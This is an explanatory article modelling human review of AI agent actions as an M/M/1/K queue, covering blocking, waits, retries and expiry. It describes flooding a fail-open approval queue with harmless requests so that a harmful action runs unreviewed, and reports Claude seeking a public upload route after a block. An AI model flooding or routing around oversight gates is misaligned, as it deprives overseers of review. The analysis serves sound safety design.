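# Human review of AI agent actions as a finite queue: blocking, waiting times and the limits of the M/M/1/K model

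## Human approval of agent actions as a queue

Human approval of agent actions is a safety arrangement in which an AI agent must wait for a person's consent before it takes certain actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The working definition of an AI agent in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. The reviewer approves or rejects proposed actions one at a time, so the actions line up when agents propose them faster than the reviewer decides. Queueing theory is the mathematical study of waiting lines, and its simplest model of a line with limited room is the M/M/1/K queue.

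### The approval gate

An approval gate is the point at which an agent's action stops and waits for a person's decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of these gates, describes the usual design, in which software classifies each proposed action and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. Products differ in which actions they pause. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but reads files in its working directories without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. Under one of the common policies in OpenAI's documentation, Codex asks for approval only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. An agent can therefore take hundreds of steps without adding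 anything to the reviewer's queue.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes how an agent's action waits for approval. When the agent's code calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the system records the call and its arguments, then pauses before the tool runs. The reviewer's screen can list the pending call with options to approve or reject it. After approval, the code restarts from the beginning, reads the results of its earlier calls from a log, runs the approved call and continues. For slower business tasks, such as signing off an expense, Cloudflare's sample code waits up to seven days before escalating to a manager. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after twenty-four.

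The software can hold a request for months using almost no computing resources, but the reviewer's time is scarce. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day to a reviewer and one that escalates five hundred. If each review takes a minute, the first guard takes up five minutes of the reviewer's day and the second takes up eight hours and twenty minutes, which is longer than most people's working day. The paper judges that the second guard has more oversight but a worse outcome, because every request uses up attention and pushes the reviewer towards approving without looking.

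Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions there come from agents waiting for human input. Anthropic builds these agents and uses them far more heavily than an ordinary company does, so these figures are better evidence of where heavy use leads than of what a typical office looks like now.

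People also supervise less closely as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's autonomy study, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The study offers two possible explanations: approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom anyway. The data cannot distinguish between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

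### Who decides in late 2026

In February 2026, Claude Code still asked its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week.

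Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which file reads, searches and other actions that cannot change anything run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower second stage, with written reasoning, to whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way. The user gets involved when the agent asks or after repeated blocks.

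OpenAI took a similar step with Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but a separate reviewing agent handled them, approving 713 and rejecting 7. After the 7 rejections, the working agent found another way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. In May 2026 OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer and the reviewing agent as an option.

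Larger pieces of work are sorted in the same way. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a classifier that decides whether a proposed code change needs approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team tracks how long each change waits for a person, and monitors the rates of reverted changes and incidents to check that the time saved in review is not later spent on repairs.

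People therefore see fewer actions, and less typical ones. Filtering greatly reduces the number of requests, but it need not reduce the reviewer's work by the same factor. Suppose the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot all came within one hour. Under manual approval, 720 requests at a minute each would keep twelve reviewers busy for that hour. With the filter, three requests would take three minutes at the same pace. But those three are the cases that neither the working agent nor the reviewing agent could settle, and if each takes twenty minutes to understand, they fill one reviewer's hour. Anthropic still recommends careful manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

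### The queueing notions

Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Exchange, published the first paper on what became queueing theory in 1909. An exchange had a limited number of lines, and it needed enough of them that callers seldom found them all busy and had to wait or give up. Erlang assumed that calls arrived at random, which suited a city of subscribers who called independently of one another. An approval gate raises the same problem, with human reviewers in place of lines. But its requests may come from a handful of agents, each choosing its next step based on its last, so the assumption of random arrivals may suit it less well.

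Queueing models of agent oversight already exist. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, argues that the "effective" human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act implies an operator who is available when an agent escalates. It models escalations as random arrivals at a group of operators with an unlimited waiting line. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies related formulas to teams that handle some tasks by hand and some with AI help, and shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task while lengthening the average wait. Unlike SARC's model, the M/M/1/K queue has one reviewer and a line that can fill up.

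**Poisson stream.** In a Poisson stream, arrivals come one at a time, independently of each other, at a constant average rate λ. The number that arrive in a period of length $t$ then follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(n \text{ arrivals in time } t) = \frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

If actions arrive at an average rate of 48 an hour, or 0.8 a minute, the chance of no action in any given minute is 45%, of exactly one 36%, of two 14%, and of three or more about 5%. Because several actions can arrive in the same minute even when the average rate is steady, a queue can form even if the reviewer is fast enough on average.

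**Exponential time.** The gaps between arrivals in a Poisson stream follow the exponential distribution, and the M/M/1/K model gives review times the same shape. If the reviewer completes μ reviews an hour while continuously busy, the chance that a review lasts longer than $t$ is

$$P(S > t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

With a mean of one minute, half of all reviews take less than 42 seconds, 37% take more than a minute and 5% take more than three. The distribution has no memory. Given that a review has already lasted a time $s$, the chance that it lasts at least $t$ longer is

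$$P(S > s+t \mid S > s) = \frac{e^{-\mu(s+t)}}{e^{-\mu s}} = e^{-\mu t}$$

which does not depend on $s$. A review that has been going for three minutes has, on average, one more minute to run, exactly as it had at the start. Compare a reviewer who works through a fixed checklist in exactly sixty seconds: after fifty seconds, ten remain. Real reviewing surely lies somewhere else again, but memorylessness makes the mathematics short. To predict what happens next, one needs to know only how many actions are in the system. How long the current review has lasted, and when the last action arrived, make no difference.

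**Kendall's notation.** The name M/M/1/K follows a shorthand that the mathematician David Kendall introduced in 1953 and others extended.

- The first M describes the arrivals. It stands for "Markovian" or "memoryless" and means a Poisson stream.
- The second M describes the service times, here exponential. A D in this place would mean a constant time and a G any distribution at all.
- The 1 is the number of servers.
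- K is the capacity, the most customers the system can hold. If the K is missing, the line has no limit.

Two further positions in the notation give the size of the population that customers come from and the order of service. They are left empty when the population is unlimited and the server takes customers in order of arrival. Books differ on whether the capacity K includes the customer in service. Here it does, so K = 5 means one action under review and at most four waiting.

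The **offered load** ρ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, λ/μ. It measures how much reviewing work arrives per unit of the reviewer's time. If agents submit 48 actions an hour and each takes an average of one minute to review, they create 48 minutes of work per hour, so ρ = 0.8. The offered load counts every submitted action, including those that arrive when the queue is full, so it can exceed 1, unlike the share of time the reviewer is busy.

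**Little's law.** In any system that runs for a long time without piling up endlessly, the average number of items inside equals the rate at which items enter multiplied by the average time each one stays:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{accepted}} \, W$$

Little's law follows from adding up the same time in two ways. If someone notes every minute how many actions are in the system, the sum of those counts is a total in action-minutes. Adding up how long each action stayed gives the same total. Dividing both sums by the length of the period gives the two sides of the equation. The argument does not depend on Poisson arrivals or exponential times, so the law holds even where the rest of the M/M/1/K model fails. If a reviewer's list holds six actions on average, counting the one on screen, and the reviewer finishes 40 an hour, then an action spends an average of 6/40 of an hour there, or nine minutes.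 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the approval queue and the number of approvals per hour. Little's law can be used to check such figures if the average length of the list is also known.

Little's law also applies to the reviewer alone, excluding the waiting line. A reviewer who completes 45 reviews an hour at an average of one minute each is busy 75% of the time. In a finite queue, the formula must use the rate of accepted actions, because using the rate of submitted actions understates the average time an action spends in the system.

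**PASTA** stands for "Poisson arrivals see time averages". If actions arrive in a Poisson stream, the share of them that arrive while the system is in a given state equals the share of time the system spends in that state. A queue that is full for a tenth of the day blocks a tenth of the actions. This holds because the chance of an arrival in the next second is the same whatever the state of the queue.

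Other streams break the rule. Suppose an action arrives exactly every 75 seconds and each review takes exactly 60 seconds. The reviewer is busy 80% of the time, yet no action ever arrives while the reviewer is busy. If an agent instead submits ten actions at once, once an hour, to a queue with five places, the queue accepts five and blocks five. The blocking probability is one half, although the queue is full for only one minute each hour, until the reviewer finishes the first action. A dashboard that shows how much of the day the queue was full would greatly understate the blocking.

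### The review queue in the model's terms

The parts of the model correspond to the parts of an approval system as follows. The right-hand column gives an example used throughout.

| Queueing term | In the review of agent actions | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An agent action that needs approval | λ = 48 an hour, one every 75 seconds on average |
| Server | The reviewer | One person, μ = 60 an hour while busy |
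| Waiting room | The list of pending actions | 4 places, plus the action under review: K = 5 |
| Blocked customer | An action submitted while the system is full | Leaves at once and does not come back |
| Service discipline | The order in which the reviewer takes actions | First come, first served |

These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements. At the ratios in OpenAI's snapshot, 48 requests an hour would reach a person if agents took about 670 actions an hour and a person had to approve everything outside the sandbox, or if agents took about 160,000 actions an hour and an automated reviewer went first. So the reviewer in the example could be an engineer watching a few agents by hand, or someone on duty for a whole company's escalations.

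In the model, an action that arrives when the queue is full is blocked and disappears. In a real system, somebody has to decide whether the software refuses the blocked action, lets it run without review, or makes the agent hold it and try again. These options have very different consequences for safety. The capacity K is also partly a choice. Software can store thousands of requests, so a limit of five usually means that a designer has capped the list, perhaps because the last requests in a long list would be out of date by the time anyone reviewed them.

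With λ, μ and K fixed, the model gives the probability that a submitted action is reviewed and the time it waits for review. It doesn't measure the quality of the review. If a reviewer approves every action after two seconds, the service rate is 1,800 an hour, the offered load falls from 0.8 to below 0.03, and the queue is almost never full. This reviewer does very well on blocking and waiting time despite never rejecting an action.

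Good judgement is hard to define because reviewers disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the danger is clear, it is possible to measure the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous actions reviewed that the reviewer rejects. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would approve about six in seven dangerous actions even if the queue never turned an action away or kept one waiting.

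## Blocking: how often an action finds the queue full

The queue in the example turns away about one action in eleven, although the reviewer is idle more than a quarter of the time. Both figures come from calculating the share of time the system spends with zero actions in it, one, two, and so on up to K.

### From flows to state probabilities

Let $p_n$ be the long-run share of time in which exactly $n$ actions are in the system. The number of actions goes up by one when the queue accepts an action and down by one when the reviewer finishes one. After the system moves from $n$ to $n+1$, it must move back from $n+1$ to $n$ before it can move up from $n$ again. The counts of these upward and downward moves therefore never differ by more than one, so over a long period their rates are equal.

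The system is in state $n$ for a share $p_n$ of the time, and actions arrive at rate λ during that time, so it crosses upwards $\lambda p_n$ times an hour. It is in state $n+1$ for a share $p_{n+1}$ of the time, and the reviewer then finishes actions at rate μ, so it crosses downwards $\mu p_{n+1}$ times an hour. This step needs the memoryless review time, without which the downward rate would also depend on how long the current review had lasted. Setting the two rates equal gives one equation for each pair of neighbouring states:

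$$\lambda p_n = \mu p_{n+1}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$$

In the lecture slides *Summary of M/M/\*/\* systems*, Fodor calls these the local balance equations. Dividing by μ gives $p_{n+1} = \rho\, p_n$. Each state is ρ times as likely as the one below it, so $p_n = \rho^n p_0$.

Only $p_0$ is still unknown. The shares must add up to 1:

$$p_0\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^K) = 1$$

Multiplying the sum in brackets by $1-\rho$ cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves $1-\rho^{K+1}$. Hence

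$$p_n = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\rho^n}{1-\rho^{K+1}} \quad (\rho \neq 1), \qquad p_n = \frac{1}{K+1} \quad (\rho = 1)$$

The case ρ = 1 needs its own formula because the general one would divide zero by zero. The sum in brackets is then K + 1 ones, so each state has probability 1/(K+1). *Variations of the M/M/1 Queuing System* (Bestavros) gives the same value as the chance that such a system rejects a request. With five places and a reviewer who works exactly as fast as the agents submit actions, one action in six would find the queue full.

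The derivation does not use the order in which the reviewer takes the actions. Hossfeld (2021) obtains the same probabilities for a server that divides its capacity equally among all the jobs present. An action is therefore equally likely to find the queue full whether the reviewer finishes reviews in order or keeps several open and switches between them, provided that switching takes no time.

### The example, and the choice of K

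With ρ = 0.8 and K = 5, the powers of ρ add up to 3.689, and $p_0$ is 1/3.689, or 27.1%.

| Actions in the system | Relative weight $\rho^n$ | Share of time | Minutes in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27.1% | 130 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 21.7% | 104 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 17.3% | 83 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 13.9% | 67 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 11.1% | 53 |
| 5 (full) | 0.328 | 8.9% | 43 |

The queue blocks 8.9% of the 48 actions that agents submit each hour, or 4.3, and accepts the other 43.7. This matches the number of reviews completed, since a reviewer who is busy 72.9% of the time and works at 60 reviews an hour while busy completes 43.7. The reviewer is idle for about sixteen minutes an hour, but the queue still blocks about four actions because they arrive at other times, when it is full.

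Adding places reduces the blocking. To push it below a target $b$, set $p_K < b$ and solve for K, which for ρ below 1 gives

$$K > \frac{\ln\!\big(b/(1-\rho+b\rho)\big)}{\ln \rho}$$

For a target of 1% the right-hand side is 13.6, so the queue needs 14 places.

| K | Blocking probability | Blocked in an eight-hour day (of 384) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 171 |
| 2 | 26.2% | 101 |
| 5 | 8.9% | 34 |
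| 10 | 2.3% | 9 |
| 14 | 0.9% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.9 |

Each extra place cuts the blocking probability by at least a fifth, so the first few places bring most of the reduction. A longer queue also means a longer wait for the actions that get in, while a shorter one turns more actions away and shortens the wait for the rest. In *ZeroGate*, a design for checking approvals at the moment an agent acts, Wang (2026) warns that turning more requests away can make the service look better for those that remain. Wang wants operators to consider both the requests turned away and the service the rest receive.

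Lowering the load also reduces blocking. With the original five places, blocking falls to 0.9% if agents submit 26 actions an hour instead of 48. But at ρ = 1, meeting the same target takes 100 places. A team that sizes its queue for a comfortable load and then adds a few agents can lose most of the benefit.

### Why one number measures both time and actions

The calculation gives $p_K$ as a share of time. Reading it as a share of actions relies on the PASTA property, which *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages* (Wolff, 1982) proves from a single condition, "lack of anticipation". At every moment, future arrivals must be independent of everything the system has done so far, as they are in a Poisson stream.

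Wolff's proof uses the fact that, over any finite period, the expected number of actions that find the queue full equals the arrival rate times the expected time for which it is full. In the example, the queue is full for an average of 42.6 minutes in an eight-hour day. Actions arrive at 0.8 a minute, so on average 34.1 of the day's 384 actions find the queue full. That is 8.9%, the same as the share of time for which it is full. The proof does not depend on how review times are distributed. If they were not exponential, $p_K$ would take a different value, but it would still equal both the share of time the queue is full and the share of actions that find it full.

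When the arrival rate changes during the day, the share of actions blocked can differ from the share of time the queue is full. Wolff shows that averages over arrivals are then weighted by the arrival rate, so busy hours count for more. Suppose agents submit 60 actions an hour in the morning and 36 in the afternoon, which is still 48 on average. The queue is full for 16.7% of the morning and 3.3% of the afternoon, or 10.0% of the day, but 11.6% of the day's actions are blocked.

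### Refusing the action

The formula assumes that a blocked customer "goes away forever" (Real Statistics, *M/M/1/K Queueing Model*). This fits a driver who finds a car park full and goes to another one. An AI agent still has a task to finish after an action is blocked, so the meaning of $p_K$ depends on how the software handles blocked actions.

The cautious rule is to refuse an action that finds the queue full. OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents run commands on a user's machines, has a similar default for commands that need approval when no approver is reachable. Its documentation, *Exec approvals*, says that these commands are blocked unless the owner chooses to allow those on a pre-approved list or to allow everything. A request that does reach someone expires after 30 minutes by default and counts as denied, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*. With one-minute reviews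 and five places, practically nothing would wait that long while the reviewer is at the desk. Expiry matters when the reviewer is away, which the model doesn't include.

Under this rule $p_K$ measures lost work: 4.3 actions an hour that might have been perfectly good. The formula holds if the agent drops the action and its later submissions carry on as before. But the loss can be much larger than $p_K$ suggests. In the agent loop that *SARC* specifies, an operator's denial sends the agent back to plan something else, while a request that times out ends the whole run. Suppose a full queue had the same effect and a task needed ten approvals. With an 8.9% chance of a full queue each time, only 39% of tasks would finish, against 91% with 14 places. (This treats the ten as independent. Full spells hit neighbouring actions together, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.)

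Agents often do not give up when an action is refused. After a block in auto mode, Claude usually looks for another way, and Anthropic has manual approval return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which auto mode stopped. Refusing an action because the queue is full could plausibly set off the same kind of search, and the substitute may be more dangerous than the original. The substitute also arrives as a new action at a queue that was full a moment ago. Telling the agent that the queue was full would probably help, so that it doesn't treat the action itself as forbidden.

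### Letting it through unreviewed

If the software runs any action that arrives when the queue is full, $p_K$ becomes the share of actions that run without review. No work is lost, and the formula still holds as long as running an action unreviewed doesn't change when the agents submit their next ones. In the example, 34 actions a day would run without review.

How much safety this costs depends on the reviewer. If dangerous actions arrive at the same random moments as the rest, the share of them that the gate stops is

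$$(1 - p_K) \times \text{detection rate}$$

Overflow lowers the share of dangerous actions stopped by more percentage points when reviewers are better at catching them. A reviewer who catches 90% of the dangerous actions they see would stop 82% overall, a loss of eight points. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's paid testers, the overall share would be 12.4%, a loss of 1.2 points.

The assumption that actions arrive at random moments is weak here. If an agent submits six actions at once, at least one of them finds the five places taken and runs unreviewed, whatever the long-run average. An agent that wanted to avoid review, or an attacker who had taken control of one, could send five harmless requests and put the harmful one sixth. The 8.9% figure does not cover that case. *SARC* objects to letting actions run when no operator is available, because this switches off escalation under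 load and so defeats the legal requirement for human oversight. It requires the system to deny an action whenever no operator can rule on it while it could still be undone. Wang's *ZeroGate* likewise requires that an action not run if the queue overflows or a deadline is missed.

Some gates cover actions that are easy to undo, where a stalled agent does more harm than an occasional mistake. That is a reason to take those actions out of the queue altogether, rather than to let any action through when the queue is full. Otherwise the reviewer spends time on harmless actions when the queue is short, and dangerous ones go ahead without review when it is full.

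### Stopping the agent

The software can also make the agent hold its action until a place comes free, so no action is lost or goes unreviewed. A full queue then delays the agent, and the relevant measure is the share of actions that have to wait for a place, which $p_K$ no longer gives.

The formula fails because a stopped agent submits nothing. Suppose ten agents share the reviewer, and each stops after submitting an action until it gets an answer. When five actions are in the system, five agents have stopped, and new actions arrive at half the rate they would if the queue were empty. Fodor distinguishes the share of time a system is full from the share of arrivals it blocks, and notes that the two differ when the number of customers is limited. Here the share of arrivals blocked is smaller, because agents submit actions more slowly as the system fills. With five agents or fewer, no action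 ever finds the queue full, because each agent has at most one action in the system. K then has no effect, because the number of agents already limits how many actions can be in the system.

### Trying again later

Under the last rule, the agent waits and then resubmits the same action, as telephone callers do when they hear an engaged tone. Queueing theorists call such systems retrial queues. Phung-Duc's survey *Retrial Queueing Models* (2019) describes customers who have left but will return as being "in orbit", meaning that they wait where the server cannot see them.

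Retries raise the arrival rate that the queue experiences. Agents in the example submit 48 new actions an hour, and the queue blocks 4.3 of them. If those come back, the queue faces 52.3 attempts an hour. At that rate it blocks 11.5%, or 6.0 an hour, which also come back. The figures keep rising until the attempts that fail in an hour equal the retries made in an hour. Phung-Duc gives an approximation of this kind, due to Cohen, for systems without a waiting room, and the same idea carries over to a queue with K places. If $r$ is the rate of retries and $B(x)$ is the blocking probability at arrival rate $x$, then

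$$r = (\lambda + r)\, B(\lambda + r)$$

In the example, r = 7.6. The queue receives 55.6 attempts an hour and blocks 13.7% of them, compared with 8.9% under the simple formula. Every action eventually gets reviewed, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time instead of 73%.

Cohen's approximation treats retries as additional Poisson arrivals, which is reasonable when agents wait a long time before trying again but fails when they retry quickly. Suppose an action finds the queue full and the agent tries again ten seconds later. If review times are exponential with a mean of one minute, there is an 85% chance that the reviewer has finished nothing in those ten seconds, in which case the queue is certainly still full. Because retries follow blocks, they cluster when the queue is likely to be full. Past states of the queue therefore help to predict future arrivals, which violates Wolff's condition.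 Phung-Duc cites numerical work on call centres in which the Poisson approximation has a large error when callers redial quickly.

The delay therefore matters more than the number of attempts. If agents try once more after a long pause and then give up, the same kind of calculation gives 54.1 attempts an hour, with 12.6% of them blocked and only 1.6% of actions lost for good, down from 8.9% without the retry. A 15-minute pause would be long enough in the example, because the effect of a full queue fades with a time constant of about four minutes. The action may be out of date by then, so the agent would have to check that it still makes sense.

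At the other extreme, agents retry immediately and keep retrying. Phung-Duc notes that as the retry delay shrinks to zero, the system becomes a queue with unlimited room. The list still holds five actions, but the rest wait outside it. In an unlimited queue, the share of new actions that find five or more ahead of them is $\rho^5$, or 32.8%, compared with 13.7% for slow retries.

This extreme also distorts the blocking statistics. On average, about 1.3 actions would be waiting outside the list. If each tries once a second, the log would record about 4,700 failed attempts an hour for only 48 actions. A dashboard that counts attempts would report 99% blocking even though every action is eventually reviewed. Wang's *ZeroGate* recommends counting new arrivals, queued requests, attempts and admissions separately.

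Persistent retries also undo the protection that a limited list gives against a growing backlog. *Stability Analysis of GI/G/c/K Retrial Queue with Constant Retrial Rate* (2010) points out that when the main queue is finite, the system can become unstable only if the orbit, the group of blocked jobs waiting to retry, grows without limit. An overloaded reviewer would still see a list of five actions, while the number waiting to get onto it grew out of view.

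## Waiting: how long an accepted action takes to be reviewed

In the example, an accepted action waits an average of 1.56 minutes for its review to start and 2.56 minutes in total for an answer. With an unlimited queue, the averages would be 4 and 5 minutes. These figures come from applying Little's law to the average number of actions in the system. As in the simple blocking formula, a blocked action does not return.

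### The average wait

Multiplying each possible number of actions by its share of time, and adding up, gives the average number in the system:

$$L = \sum_{n=0}^{K} n\,p_n = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} - \frac{(K+1)\,\rho^{K+1}}{1-\rho^{K+1}} \qquad (\rho \neq 1)$$

For ρ below 1, the first term is the average number of actions in a queue with unlimited room, which is 4 in the example. The second term is the reduction due to the limit on places, which is 2.13 here. L is therefore 1.87 actions, including the one under review.

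Little's law turns this number into a time. Sztrik (2016), in *Basic Queueing Theory*, divides it by the rate at which customers actually enter:

$$W = \frac{L}{\lambda(1-p_K)}, \qquad W_q = W - \frac{1}{\mu}$$

Here $W$ is the mean response time and $W_q$ the mean waiting time. The queue accepts 43.7 actions an hour, or 0.729 a minute. Dividing 1.87 by 0.729 gives a $W$ of 2.56 minutes, and subtracting the one-minute review gives a $W_q$ of 1.56 minutes.

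Using λ instead of the accepted rate is an easy mistake, because the number of submitted actions is often the figure at hand. In the example, λ gives a response time of 2.34 minutes and a wait of 1.34 minutes, and this wait is about 15% too low. The fraction by which the response time is too low always equals the blocking probability, so the error is largest in the busiest queues. If a queue blocked half of its actions, the formula would give half the true response time.

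### The chance of a long wait

The spread of waits around the average depends on how many actions are already in the system when a new one arrives. For a submitted action, that number is $n$ with probability $p_n$. An action is accepted only if the queue isn't full, so for accepted actions we exclude $p_K$ and scale up the remaining probabilities to add to 1. The number is then $n$ with probability $p_n/(1-p_K)$, for $n$ from 0 to $K-1$.

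If it finds $n$ others and the reviewer works in order of arrival, it waits for $n$ reviews. One of these is already under way, but because review times are memoryless, the time it has left has the same distribution as a whole review. The wait is therefore the sum of $n$ independent exponential times, which follows an Erlang distribution. Such a sum exceeds $t$ exactly when a reviewer working without a break completes fewer than $n$ reviews in time $t$, and the Poisson formula gives the chance of that. Averaging over the possible values of $n$ gives

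$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \sum_{n=1}^{K-1} \frac{p_n}{1-p_K} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{(\mu t)^i}{i!}\, e^{-\mu t}$$

For a wait of more than five minutes in the example, the calculation is as follows.

| Others found on arrival | Chance of finding them | Chance that they take over 5 minutes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 23.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 12.5% | 1.9% |
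| 4 | 12.2% | 26.5% | 3.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.1% |

Review starts immediately for about three in ten actions, and one in sixteen waits more than five minutes. More than half of the actions that wait that long took the last free place.

With unlimited room the sum runs over every $n$. Virtamo, in *Queueing Theory*, carries it out for the response time, and the whole mixture reduces to a single exponential distribution with rate μ − λ. The corresponding formula for the wait is

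$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \rho\, e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$$

which is 29.4% for five minutes.

When an approval has a deadline, the distribution of waiting times matters. *SARC* gives each type of escalated action a "reversibility window", the time within which the action can be undone without growing cost. Its worked example is a purchase order of €50,000 or more, which a manager must decide on within 600 seconds. The framework calls escalation ineffective if the average wait exceeds the window. This test is weak because many actions can miss the window even when the average wait is well inside it. In the running example with unlimited room, the average wait is 4 minutes, but 10.8% of actions would wait longer than ten minutes. With five places, the share is 0.2%. A designer would do better to limit the share of actions that miss the window.

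### Why the shorter queue looks faster

Harrop's *Reject Them or Make Them Wait?* starts with a benchmark of the same Java application on Linux and Windows. Under heavy load, response times grew uncontrollably on Linux but hardly changed on Windows. The Windows machine was dropping connections, so its slowest requests were counted as errors and left out of the response times.

A limited review queue looks faster partly for this reason, but it also shortens the wait for the actions it accepts. In the example with unlimited room, 67.2% of actions arrive when fewer than five others are in the system. They wait 1.56 minutes on average, the same as accepted actions in the limited queue, because the relative chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others being in the system on arrival are the same in both queues. The other 32.8% arrive when five or more are in the system and wait 9 minutes on average. The average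 over both groups is 4 minutes.

A limit of five places removes all of these long waits by blocking only 8.9% of actions. The remaining 23.9% now find a short queue. Refusing an action saves time for several others that would have waited behind it. Even if every blocked action counts as a failure, 85.6% of submitted actions start their review within five minutes with five places, compared with 70.6% with unlimited room.

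### Choosing between blocking and waiting

Raising K from 5 to 14 meets the 1% target for blocking and more than doubles the average wait.

| K | Blocked | Mean wait of accepted actions | Accepted actions that wait over 5 minutes | Submitted actions whose review starts within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 0 min | 0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 0.44 min | 0.3% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 1.56 min | 6.1% | 85.6% |
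| 10 | 2.3% | 2.80 min | 21.1% | 77.1% |
| 14 | 0.9% | 3.36 min | 26.2% | 73.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4.00 min | 29.4% | 70.6% |

A longer queue leaves more agents idle. If there are many agents and each pending action holds up one of them, an average of 1.9 agents are stopped at any moment when the queue has 5 places, and 3.5 when it has 14.

Whether the longer wait is acceptable depends on how useful a late review is. For an overnight job, an answer after ten minutes is as good as one after a minute, so 14 places are clearly better than 5. If a review that starts after five minutes is useless, the last column is the relevant one. It is highest at five places, with 85.0% at four and 84.6% at six. With a ten-minute limit, the best choice is nine places, at 94.8%. In both cases, the best number of places is close to the number of reviews that fit into the time limit. With more places than that,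 the reviewer spends more and more time on actions that are already out of date.

Harrop prefers good service for fewer customers to bad service for all of them. That is sensible for a web server, because refused visitors can reload the page. For an approval gate, it is sensible only if the software refuses blocked actions safely. If the software lets them run instead, reducing the number of places from 14 to 5 shortens the average wait by 1.8 minutes, but about 30 more actions a day run without review.

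All these waits assume exponential review times. More irregular reviews lengthen them, as *Queue & AI* derives for an unlimited queue.

### Requests that expire

Some actions leave the queue without a review. The user may do the job by hand, the file may change, or a timer may run out. Queueing theorists call this reneging, and *Near-Optimal Adaptive Policies for Serving Stochastically Departing Customers* (2022) traces models of it back to work by Haight in 1959. In the simplest version, the time each customer will wait before leaving is exponentially distributed.

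Suppose waiting actions lapse after five minutes on average, at a rate θ of 0.2 a minute each, and a review that has started always finishes. With $n$ actions in the system, $n-1$ of them are waiting, so the downward rate is μ plus $(n-1)\theta$. The balance between neighbouring states becomes

$$\lambda\,p_{n-1} = \big(\mu + (n-1)\theta\big)\,p_n$$

The relative weights of the six states are then 1, 0.8, 0.533, 0.305, 0.152 and 0.068, which add up to 2.858. The queue is full for 0.068/2.858 of the time, so it blocks 2.4% of actions. The reviewer is busy 65.0% of the time and completes 39 reviews an hour, which is 81.3% of the 48 actions submitted each hour. The remaining 16.4% expire.

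The share of actions that nobody reviews has risen from 8.9% to 18.7%, even though the blocking probability has fallen from 8.9% to 2.4%. The average time an action spends in the line, whether it ends in review or expiry, has also fallen, from 1.56 minutes to 0.84. Both measures have fallen because actions are expiring before they are reviewed. *Approximate Performance Measures for a Single Station Two-Stage Reneging Queue* (2020) counts customers lost to blocking and to reneging in a single abandonment probability, and an approval gate should be measured the same way.

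The exponential assumption matters a great deal here, because it means an action has an 18% chance of lapsing in its first minute in the line. That may be reasonable for a user who changes their mind, but a five-minute timer can't expire that early. A fixed limit on the wait requires multiplying the weight $\rho^n$ of each state with at least one action by the chance that $n-1$ successive reviews take less than the limit in total.

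| Waiting actions | K | Blocked | Expired | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expire | 5 | 8.9% | 0% | 91.1% |
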